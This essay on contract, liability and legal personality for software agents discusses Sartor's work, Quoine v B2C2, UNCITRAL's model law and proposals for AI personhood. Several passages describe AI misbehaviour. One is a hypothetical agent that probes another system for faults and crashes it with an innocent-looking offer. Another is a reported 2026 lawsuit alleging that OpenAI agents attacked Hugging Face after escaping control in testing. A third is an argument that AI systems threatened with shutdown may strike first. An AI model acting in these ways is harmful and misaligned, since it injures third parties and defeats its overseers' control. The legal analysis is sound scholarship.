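In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a much more expensive pricing error. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. B2C2 traded there using a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written. The program calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders.

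In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program accordingly, and the program stopped generating new orders. Quoine's exchange software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price of about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,090 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

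Quoine argued that the trades were void or voidable for mistake, and lost by four judges to one. The majority held that the programs had formed valid contracts even though nobody knew about them at the time. Because both programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the majority decided what B2C2 knew by looking at what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and was trying to profit from such a mistake. He was not trying to profit from one, because he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect his firm in unexpected conditions.

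Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought this test was artificial because it required Boonen either to have foreseen this particular failure or to have believed that every possible trade at that price would be a mistake. Mance asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He thought the answer was obvious, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever they do.

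Neither side asked what B2C2's program believed. Even if they had, Sartor's approach would probably not have helped Quoine, because the judgment describes nothing in the program that tracked whether the other side was mistaken. But Sartor also allows a contract to be set aside if the counterpart *should* have noticed the mistake. He does not say how perceptive a program has to be, but holding a trading program to the standard of a reasonable human trader leads to something close to Mance's dissent.

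The majority's test would also be hard to apply to a program that learns. Suppose the buyer of the ring is another software agent, which has learned that sellers sometimes misdescribe jewellery and now searches photographs for gold marks. Its programmer did not foresee this, and its user is asleep. On the majority's test, nobody on the buyer's side knew about the mistake, whereas on Sartor's view the agent did. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for such cases, where a computer might be said "to have a mind of its own".

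Sartor's example is also difficult to apply in common-law countries. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case about a buyer who wanted old oats and received new ones. Under that case, a mistake about the quality of goods does not release a party from a contract unless the quality was a term of the contract, even if the other side noticed the mistake. The jewellery seller might therefore lose in England even if a human had misjudged the ring. The example works better in Italian law, which more readily allows a contract to be set aside for a recognisable mistake of this kind.

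### The UN's model law

In 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, Article 7 applies that procedure. Otherwise, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. That person cannot avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

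The model law is closer to the old working group than to Sartor. UNCITRAL's *Guide to Enactment* describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, and says the drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to suggest otherwise. They considered a rule for determining what a party knows or intends when a system acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, much as the Singapore majority had done. The drafters left the matter to judges because contract laws differ so much.

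The model law may nevertheless give the seller of the ring the result Sartor wanted. Under its optional Article 8, a party cannot rely on an automated action that the other party could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. The seller did not expect to offer a gold ring at the price of a silver one, and anyone who looked at the photograph should have realised this. If a court agrees that the seller also could not reasonably have expected the error, the buyer cannot enforce the sale, and the court does not have to decide what the agent believed.

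This is a serious challenge to Sartor's argument from contract law, but Article 8 has two gaps. It depends on what "the other party" knew, so if the buyer also uses an agent, the court must again decide whose knowledge counts. It also applies only to unexpected actions, so it would not help an online shop whose customer gave a false name, because the shop's software made the sale as its owner expected. UNCITRAL concedes that Article 8 departs from its usual principle of applying the same rules to contracts however people make them. Sartor meant his approach to avoid such separate rules.

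### The user as custodian

Software agents can also harm people who have no contract with their users. Some legal systems make the custodian of a thing, usually its owner or borrower, pay for damage it causes. Sartor doubts that this works well for software agents, because different people may control different parts of them. One company may hold a patent on the technology, another the copyright in the code, and a third the rights to the database. The user may be unable to read the code and forbidden to change it, so it seems unfair to make the user pay for faults in it.

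It is also unclear how far a custodian's liability should extend. If custodians are liable only when they are careless, victims will often get nothing, since these programs can act in ways a careful user could not have predicted or controlled. If custodians are always liable, users face unpredictable costs from events beyond their control. Sartor mentions a compromise from the economic analysis of law, which places liability on whoever could most cheaply have prevented the damage or insured against it. Depending on the fault, this might be the developer, the owner or the user. So far, he says, software agents raise much the same problems as other technology.

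### Two identical messages

The new problem is that an agent can cause harm deliberately. Sartor imagines an agent that sends another computer system the message "price offered Euro 75". The receiving system has a fault, and the message makes it crash. In one version the agent was making an honest offer, while in the other it knew about the fault and sent the message to cause the crash.

Lawyers often limit liability to the normal effects of an act. A price offer does not normally crash a computer, so neither user would be liable under this rule. Sartor considers that absurd in the second case, because it would encourage people to build agents that look for weaknesses in other systems and exploit them with harmless-looking messages. He concludes that the user should be liable for damage that the agent intended or foresaw, even if it resulted from unusual circumstances that the agent knew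 about. The user should also be liable if the agent failed to take the care its activity required. If the agent took proper care, the user should not be liable unless the law would hold the user strictly liable for doing the same thing.

This resembles vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer could not have foreseen them. In Sartor's version, only the user is liable. He treats an agent that falls short of a duty of care as a faulty device, and the user pays as the owner of any faulty machine would.

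The argument leaves out another way to remove the bad incentive, which is to make the user liable in both cases. This would be hard on honest users, who would have to pay for faults in other people's systems, but courts would not have to investigate a program's motives. Sartor assumes, for the sake of the example, that there are enough clues to tell the two agents apart. In practice, telling them apart may be the hardest part of the case, because they sent exactly the same message.

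The evidence would have to come from the agent's internal states or its history. Investigators might find in a log that the agent had tested the receiving system for faults, or had noted that a crash would eliminate a competing bidder. They could also run a copy of the agent against a repaired version of the system. An honest agent would still have a reason to send its offer, but one that only wanted to cause a crash would not. This test would be less conclusive if the agent's behaviour varied from run to run or if nobody had saved its state at the time. Inspecting an agent could also expose commercial secrets in its memory. Sartor notes that a seller who learned the highest price a buyer's agent would pay would have a decisive advantage in negotiations.

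### Foreseeability instead of intention

Under much of the current law, courts do not have to decide what the agent intended. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning. It can presume a defect if the evidence is too technical for the victim to prove one, or if the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.

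This would help with the problem of proof, but the directive covers only part of Sartor's example. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data they use only for work, so a company whose sales system crashed could not claim. The agent's purpose might also affect whether it counts as defective. A program that deliberately crashes other people's computers is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect, but one that sends an ordinary offer may be working perfectly.

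California has focused on what the developer should have foreseen. In November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges violations of its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and seeks to end a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders against the alleged practices, a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, restitution, and the surrender of any profits.

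*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. It also alleges that the company obstructed the investigation by refusing to provide detailed information about them, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026).

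A claim based on foreseeability concerns what the company knew and did, so the state may not have to prove that the agents intended any harm. This approach works well against a defendant that built the agents, ran the tests and had records of earlier incidents. It would work less well against a user who had bought an agent from another company and had no warning that it might attack anyone. If that agent deliberately crashed a stranger's system, the victim might be unable to show that the user should have foreseen the attack, but under Sartor's rule the user would still have to pay.

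## Whether software agents can hold rights and duties

In Sartor's contract and accident cases, the user gets the rights and pays the damages, while the agent owns nothing and owes nothing. Sartor also asks whether the law should give agents rights and duties of their own, and starts by separating three abilities:

- having rights and duties
- creating rights and duties for oneself through intentional acts
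- creating rights and duties for someone else through intentional acts

Legal personality, in a broad sense, consists of having rights and duties and being able to create them for oneself. The ability to bind someone else is separate and usually depends on that person's permission. For example, a legal person cannot sell a neighbour's car unless the neighbour has authorised it. Conversely, an agent that buys a laptop for its user does not have to be a legal person, because the user owns the laptop and owes the price. The agent needs only the user's delegation and the ability to act intentionally, and Sartor has already argued that software agents can have that ability.

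### An agent with its own fund

Sartor imagines a software agent that buys commodities online and resells them at a higher price, to see what legal personality would add. The user transfers electronic money to the agent, which trades with this fund in its own name. The agent owns the commodities it buys until it passes them on. The parties it trades with don't know who the user is, so they need to know how much money is in the fund before they make a contract.

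Sartor describes two versions of this arrangement. In the milder one, creditors claim against the agent's fund first. If the fund is too small, they find out who the user is and claim the rest from him or her. Sartor does not consider this full legal personality, which would require the agent's money to be completely separate from the user's, so that the user could lose only what he or she had put into the fund.

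To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a user gives an agent €10,000. The agent promises to deliver coffee but doesn't, and owes the buyer €14,000 in damages. The buyer can find the user, who has plenty of money.

| Arrangement | Fund pays | User pays | Buyer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts in the user's name, without a fund | – | €14,000 | €0 |
| The agent has a fund, and the user covers any shortfall | €10,000 | €4,000 | €0 |
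| The agent has a fund, and the user owes nothing more | €10,000 | €0 | €4,000 |

The user supplied the money in the fund, so a user who also has to cover the shortfall loses €14,000 in total, the same as if the agent had no fund. This arrangement protects the user's anonymity, at least until something goes wrong, but not the user's wealth. Complete separation limits the user's loss by leaving the buyer €4,000 short.

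The buyer could have checked the fund and refused such a large contract, but someone whose computer the agent crashes doesn't get that chance. Sartor's model therefore works better for contracts than for accidents, a difference he doesn't discuss.

### Why Sartor prefers a company

Sartor sees three difficulties with making agents legal persons. First, an agent has no fixed location, so it is unclear where a creditor should sue it. Second, an agent can disappear if someone deletes it or stores it on a device that nobody else can reach, and it can split into modules or make indistinguishable copies of itself. It would then be hard to say which program owed the money. Third, the user could abuse the arrangement by emptying the fund. In the coffee example, the user might "sell" the agent a worthless file for €9,000, leaving €1,000 for the buyer. This works only if the user is not liable for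 the shortfall.

He also suggests partial remedies. The agent's legal address could be that of the bank holding its fund, and the authorities could place special controls on agents with legal personality. The law could also attribute to an agent any act that carries its digital signature, so that nobody would have to decide which copy of the agent was the original. But copying the program might also copy the key it signs with, so somebody would have to keep that key secure.

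A personified agent with a registered address, some capital, an authorised signature and outside supervision would look very much like a company, and Sartor thinks it would be easier and less risky to use a real one. People could set up a company for online trading and have software agents do business in its name, with the agents' will counting as the company's will. Creditors would sue the company at its address, relying on its capital and on the existing remedies against companies that default. The users could remain anonymous to their trading partners and limit their liability, at least to some extent, without anyone having to decide whether software can be a person.

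### Duties inside a marketplace

Agents could also have duties without any change in the law. Sartor points out that an online marketplace can have rules that apply directly to the agents trading there and give them rights and duties within the marketplace. The legal system would not recognise these rights and duties, but they could still have legal consequences through the contract between the marketplace and the user.

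A marketplace might prohibit agents from withdrawing a bid in the last minute of an auction. An agent that does so breaks the marketplace's rule. Its user, who agreed when joining to pay for such violations, owes a penalty that a court can enforce.

One could describe the same arrangement as a duty on the *user* to make sure the agent doesn't withdraw late bids. A court would reach the same result either way. The difference matters more to designers, because Sartor suggests building agents that can adopt and comply with norms. Such an agent might apply a rule sensibly in situations its user had not anticipated. It would also seem to need some ability to see itself as bound by a norm, which is close to the reflexive intentionality that Sartor denies to software agents elsewhere in the article.

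### Personality for the machine's sake

All these considerations are practical. Sartor sets aside whether some future machines might deserve legal protection because of their intrinsic value, and refers to other authors on that question, including Lawrence Solum, Samir Chopra and Laurence White.

Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) uses two imaginary legal cases to find out which philosophical disputes about AI would make a practical difference. In the first, someone tries to appoint an AI as a trustee, who manages property for the benefit of others. A trustee normally holds the property in its own name, so this job requires more than Sartor's agents can do when they only represent a user. In the second, an AI claims individual rights under the US Constitution.

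In *AI as Legal Persons*, a survey of the debate, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor identify two objections to the AI trustee. The first is that a trustee must answer for its wrongdoing, although an AI might buy insurance to cover the cost. The second is that an AI could not handle unforeseen circumstances and moral dilemmas that call for human judgment. The second objection has weakened considerably since 1992, because language models can respond to situations that nobody programmed them for. The first has not, because insurance compensates the victim without making the trustee answer for what it did. On the constitutional claim, Novelli and his colleagues read Solum as treating AI's lack of moral responsibility and human-like intentionality as a serious barrier.

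Solum and Sartor both ask what a theory of mind would change in practice. Chopra and White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) is even closer to Sartor. It also relies on the intentional stance, and recommends treating artificial agents as legal agents of their users. But Chopra and White are more open than Sartor to legal personality, which they think the law could grant if it proved useful. Sartor's 2009 article cites an earlier paper of theirs, so the resemblance is not evidence that they took the idea from him.

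### Teubner's hybrids

The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner gives a different reason for treating machines as actors. *Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner, 2007) begins with a trial in 1522, when a church court in Autun, France, charged some rats with destroying the barley crop. Their lawyer argued so well that the court could not settle on a deadline for them to appear, and the rats won by default.

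Teubner thinks people personify things to cope with uncertainty. If we cannot tell how something works, we can stop asking what causes its behaviour and ask how it will respond to us. This lets us act, observe the response and adjust. This approach is close to the intentional stance, and Teubner cites Dennett on this point. Like Sartor, he uses the example of playing chess against Deep Blue.

Teubner's argument comes mainly from sociology. Niklas Luhmann held that only humans and social systems, such as companies and states, can act. Bruno Latour held that other things can act too, including associations of people and non-humans, which he called "hybrids". Teubner proposes that the law treat some hybrids as actors in their own right. The humans in a hybrid would act on its behalf, as managers act for a company, while the machines would strongly influence what it did. The law could then give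 the hybrid rights and duties and hold it liable. Teubner also expects an actor's status to vary between fields, so software might be accepted in some markets but not in politics.

Sartor's online business, in which managers, employees and software each know only part of what is going on, would be a good example of a hybrid. But Sartor does not need a new legal person there, because the company already is one. Teubner's idea would matter more where no organisation already combined the people with the software.

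The step from personification to rights also needs more support. A chess player can cope with uncertainty by treating Deep Blue as an opponent, but this does not require giving Deep Blue the right to own property. Teubner later became more specific about what the law should grant in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018). He distinguished software agents, associations of humans and computers, and systems of many agents, and rejected full personality for all three in favour of a limited status fitted to the risks and role of each.

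Sartor's 2009 reference list includes the journal version of Teubner's argument. Sartor and Teubner have since worked together on the survey by Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2024), whose published version adds Teubner as a fourth author.

### A fund without a person

Pagallo (2013), in *The Laws of Robots*, finds a precedent for the agent's fund in ancient Rome. Enslaved people had no legal rights, but some acted as estate managers, bankers or merchants using a *peculium*, a fund that the slaveholder let them manage. Pagallo suggests a "digital peculium" to guarantee the obligations that robots take on. It would prevent robots' decisions from ruining their owners and give counterparties some protection.

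Pagallo's language closely resembles Sartor's. He describes robots as able to produce rights and obligations for humans through their own intentional acts, and calls commercial software agents "cognitive automata". The shared vocabulary suggests influence but does not prove it.

The Roman precedent also separates limited liability from legal personality, while Sartor's model of full personality combines them. A legislature could limit the user's liability to the money in a fund without giving the agent any rights or duties. In the coffee example, the buyer would still recover €10,000 and lose €4,000, but the money would belong to the user throughout. Anyone who wants personality for the sake of limited liability therefore has to explain why a cap would not be enough.

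### The "electronic persons" proposal

In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on robotics. It suggested that the most advanced autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", partly to deal with damage for which nobody else could reasonably be held responsible. According to the survey by Novelli and colleagues, 156 experts from 14 countries opposed this in an open letter. The European Commission did not take up the proposal.

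Later in 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published one of the main criticisms, arguing that manufacturers and developers could use an AI's legal personality to shield themselves from responsibility for what it did. Sartor had raised a similar concern about users who empty an agent's fund, but this objection is broader because it applies even if everyone is honest. For example, a developer might give a robot a fund of €10,000 when it can cause millions of euros in damage.

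The objection is strongest against complete separation. If the user or developer has to cover the shortfall, personality does not shield them, but it also achieves little. A legislature could also require a larger fund or compulsory insurance. An expert group appointed by the Commission recommended insurance for high-risk AI, strict liability, and rules requiring systems to keep logs, all without granting AI legal personality. This would compensate victims and leave someone with a reason to prevent the damage.

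Companies raise the same problem, since their owners also have limited liability. But Novelli and colleagues note that courts can sometimes disregard a company's separate personality and hold the people behind it responsible. Giving companies legal personality also encourages people to invest and do business together, and it is harder to identify a comparable benefit from making an AI a legal person. Sartor's trading agent might offer one, because some people would use such an agent only if they could limit their losses, but they can already do that through a company.

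### Sartor's later position

Sartor has become more open to legal personality for software agents since 2009, when he thought it neither necessary nor advisable. *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, 2021) argues that the time has come to consider legal personality as part of a broader legal approach to autonomous AI. It cites Sartor's 2009 article for the idea that a program can use information about the world to pursue goals flexibly. It adds that people dealing with such a system have to rely on the intentions the system displays, whatever its human controllers originally intended.

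They are also less satisfied with the company model. As autonomous systems become more common, setting up a company for each one might be expensive, inefficient and bad for tax. This is a fair objection if every agent needs a separate fund, but one company can run thousands of agents if they can share its capital. Italian law also allows a company to set aside part of its assets for a particular business, as the authors mention.

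Novelli and colleagues do not think any single property qualifies a system for personality. An advanced AI might reason well without feeling anything, and many animals feel pain but cannot understand legal duties. Whether a system should have personality may also depend on the country, the area of law (such as criminal or contract law), and where the system is used (such as online commerce or health care). They therefore suggest a halfway status called "legal subjectivity", which requires only the ability to have at least one right or duty. Italian courts have used this idea for unborn children, who are not persons under the civil code but can be owed damages for injuries.

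For AI, this status might limit users' liability and give legal recognition to the contracts a system makes, even if the resulting rights and duties still belong to the user. The authors think the transition to full personality might be under way if the law limited users' liability to the resources they had committed to a system. This limit is essentially the complete separation that Sartor described in 2009.

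Legal subjectivity may help legislators compromise, but the term does little to settle what they should do, because it would cover both a system with one minor right and a system with nearly all the rights of a company. Pagallo's fund also shows that liability can be capped without granting legal personality. It would be clearer to debate each right, duty and cap separately.

The later survey, by Novelli and colleagues, makes more cautious predictions. They expected the EU debate to remain largely inactive for some years, because European law treats AI as a product. They also thought the debate might not have to deal with human-level AI in the next 5 to 20 years, a timeline that already looks too slow. They doubted that courts would grant personality without legislation, citing Nadia Banteka's study of US cases on artificial entities. A basis in statute was the most common condition for personality,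 at 45 per cent, followed by the right to sue and be sued, at 15 per cent. The second condition is circular as a test, because the right to sue is partly what personality provides.

### Duties without rights, and rights for human safety

Some recent proposals separate rights from duties. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when users request them, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would impose duties directly on the agents without having to give them rights. Sartor also gives agents duties in his marketplace, but he leaves those duties outside the legal system. O'Keefe and colleagues can be more ambitious partly because language models can read ordinary legal texts, so programmers need not translate each law into code. Someone still has to bear the consequences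 when an agent disobeys, since an agent with no money cannot pay a fine.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), start with rights instead, and consider future AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. If humans can switch off such a system or take whatever it has, it may have reason to attack first, and humans have similar reasons to act against it. Salib and Goldstein argue that letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm would give both sides something to gain from peace.

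Salib and Goldstein's argument is practical, like Sartor's, but it concerns a different kind of agent. Sartor's trader holds money temporarily and pursues goals its user gave it, so its property rights mainly benefit the user. Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only if the AI wants something for itself and expects humans to respect its rights, so it would do little for an ordinary shopping agent.

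Several US states have moved in the opposite direction. In 2022, Idaho ruled out personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2023, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person, and in 2024, Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. These laws do not stop an agent from making contracts for its user, or a company from trading through agents. It is less clear whether they rule out a halfway status, because a court would have to decide how many rights or duties an AI system could have before it counted as a person.
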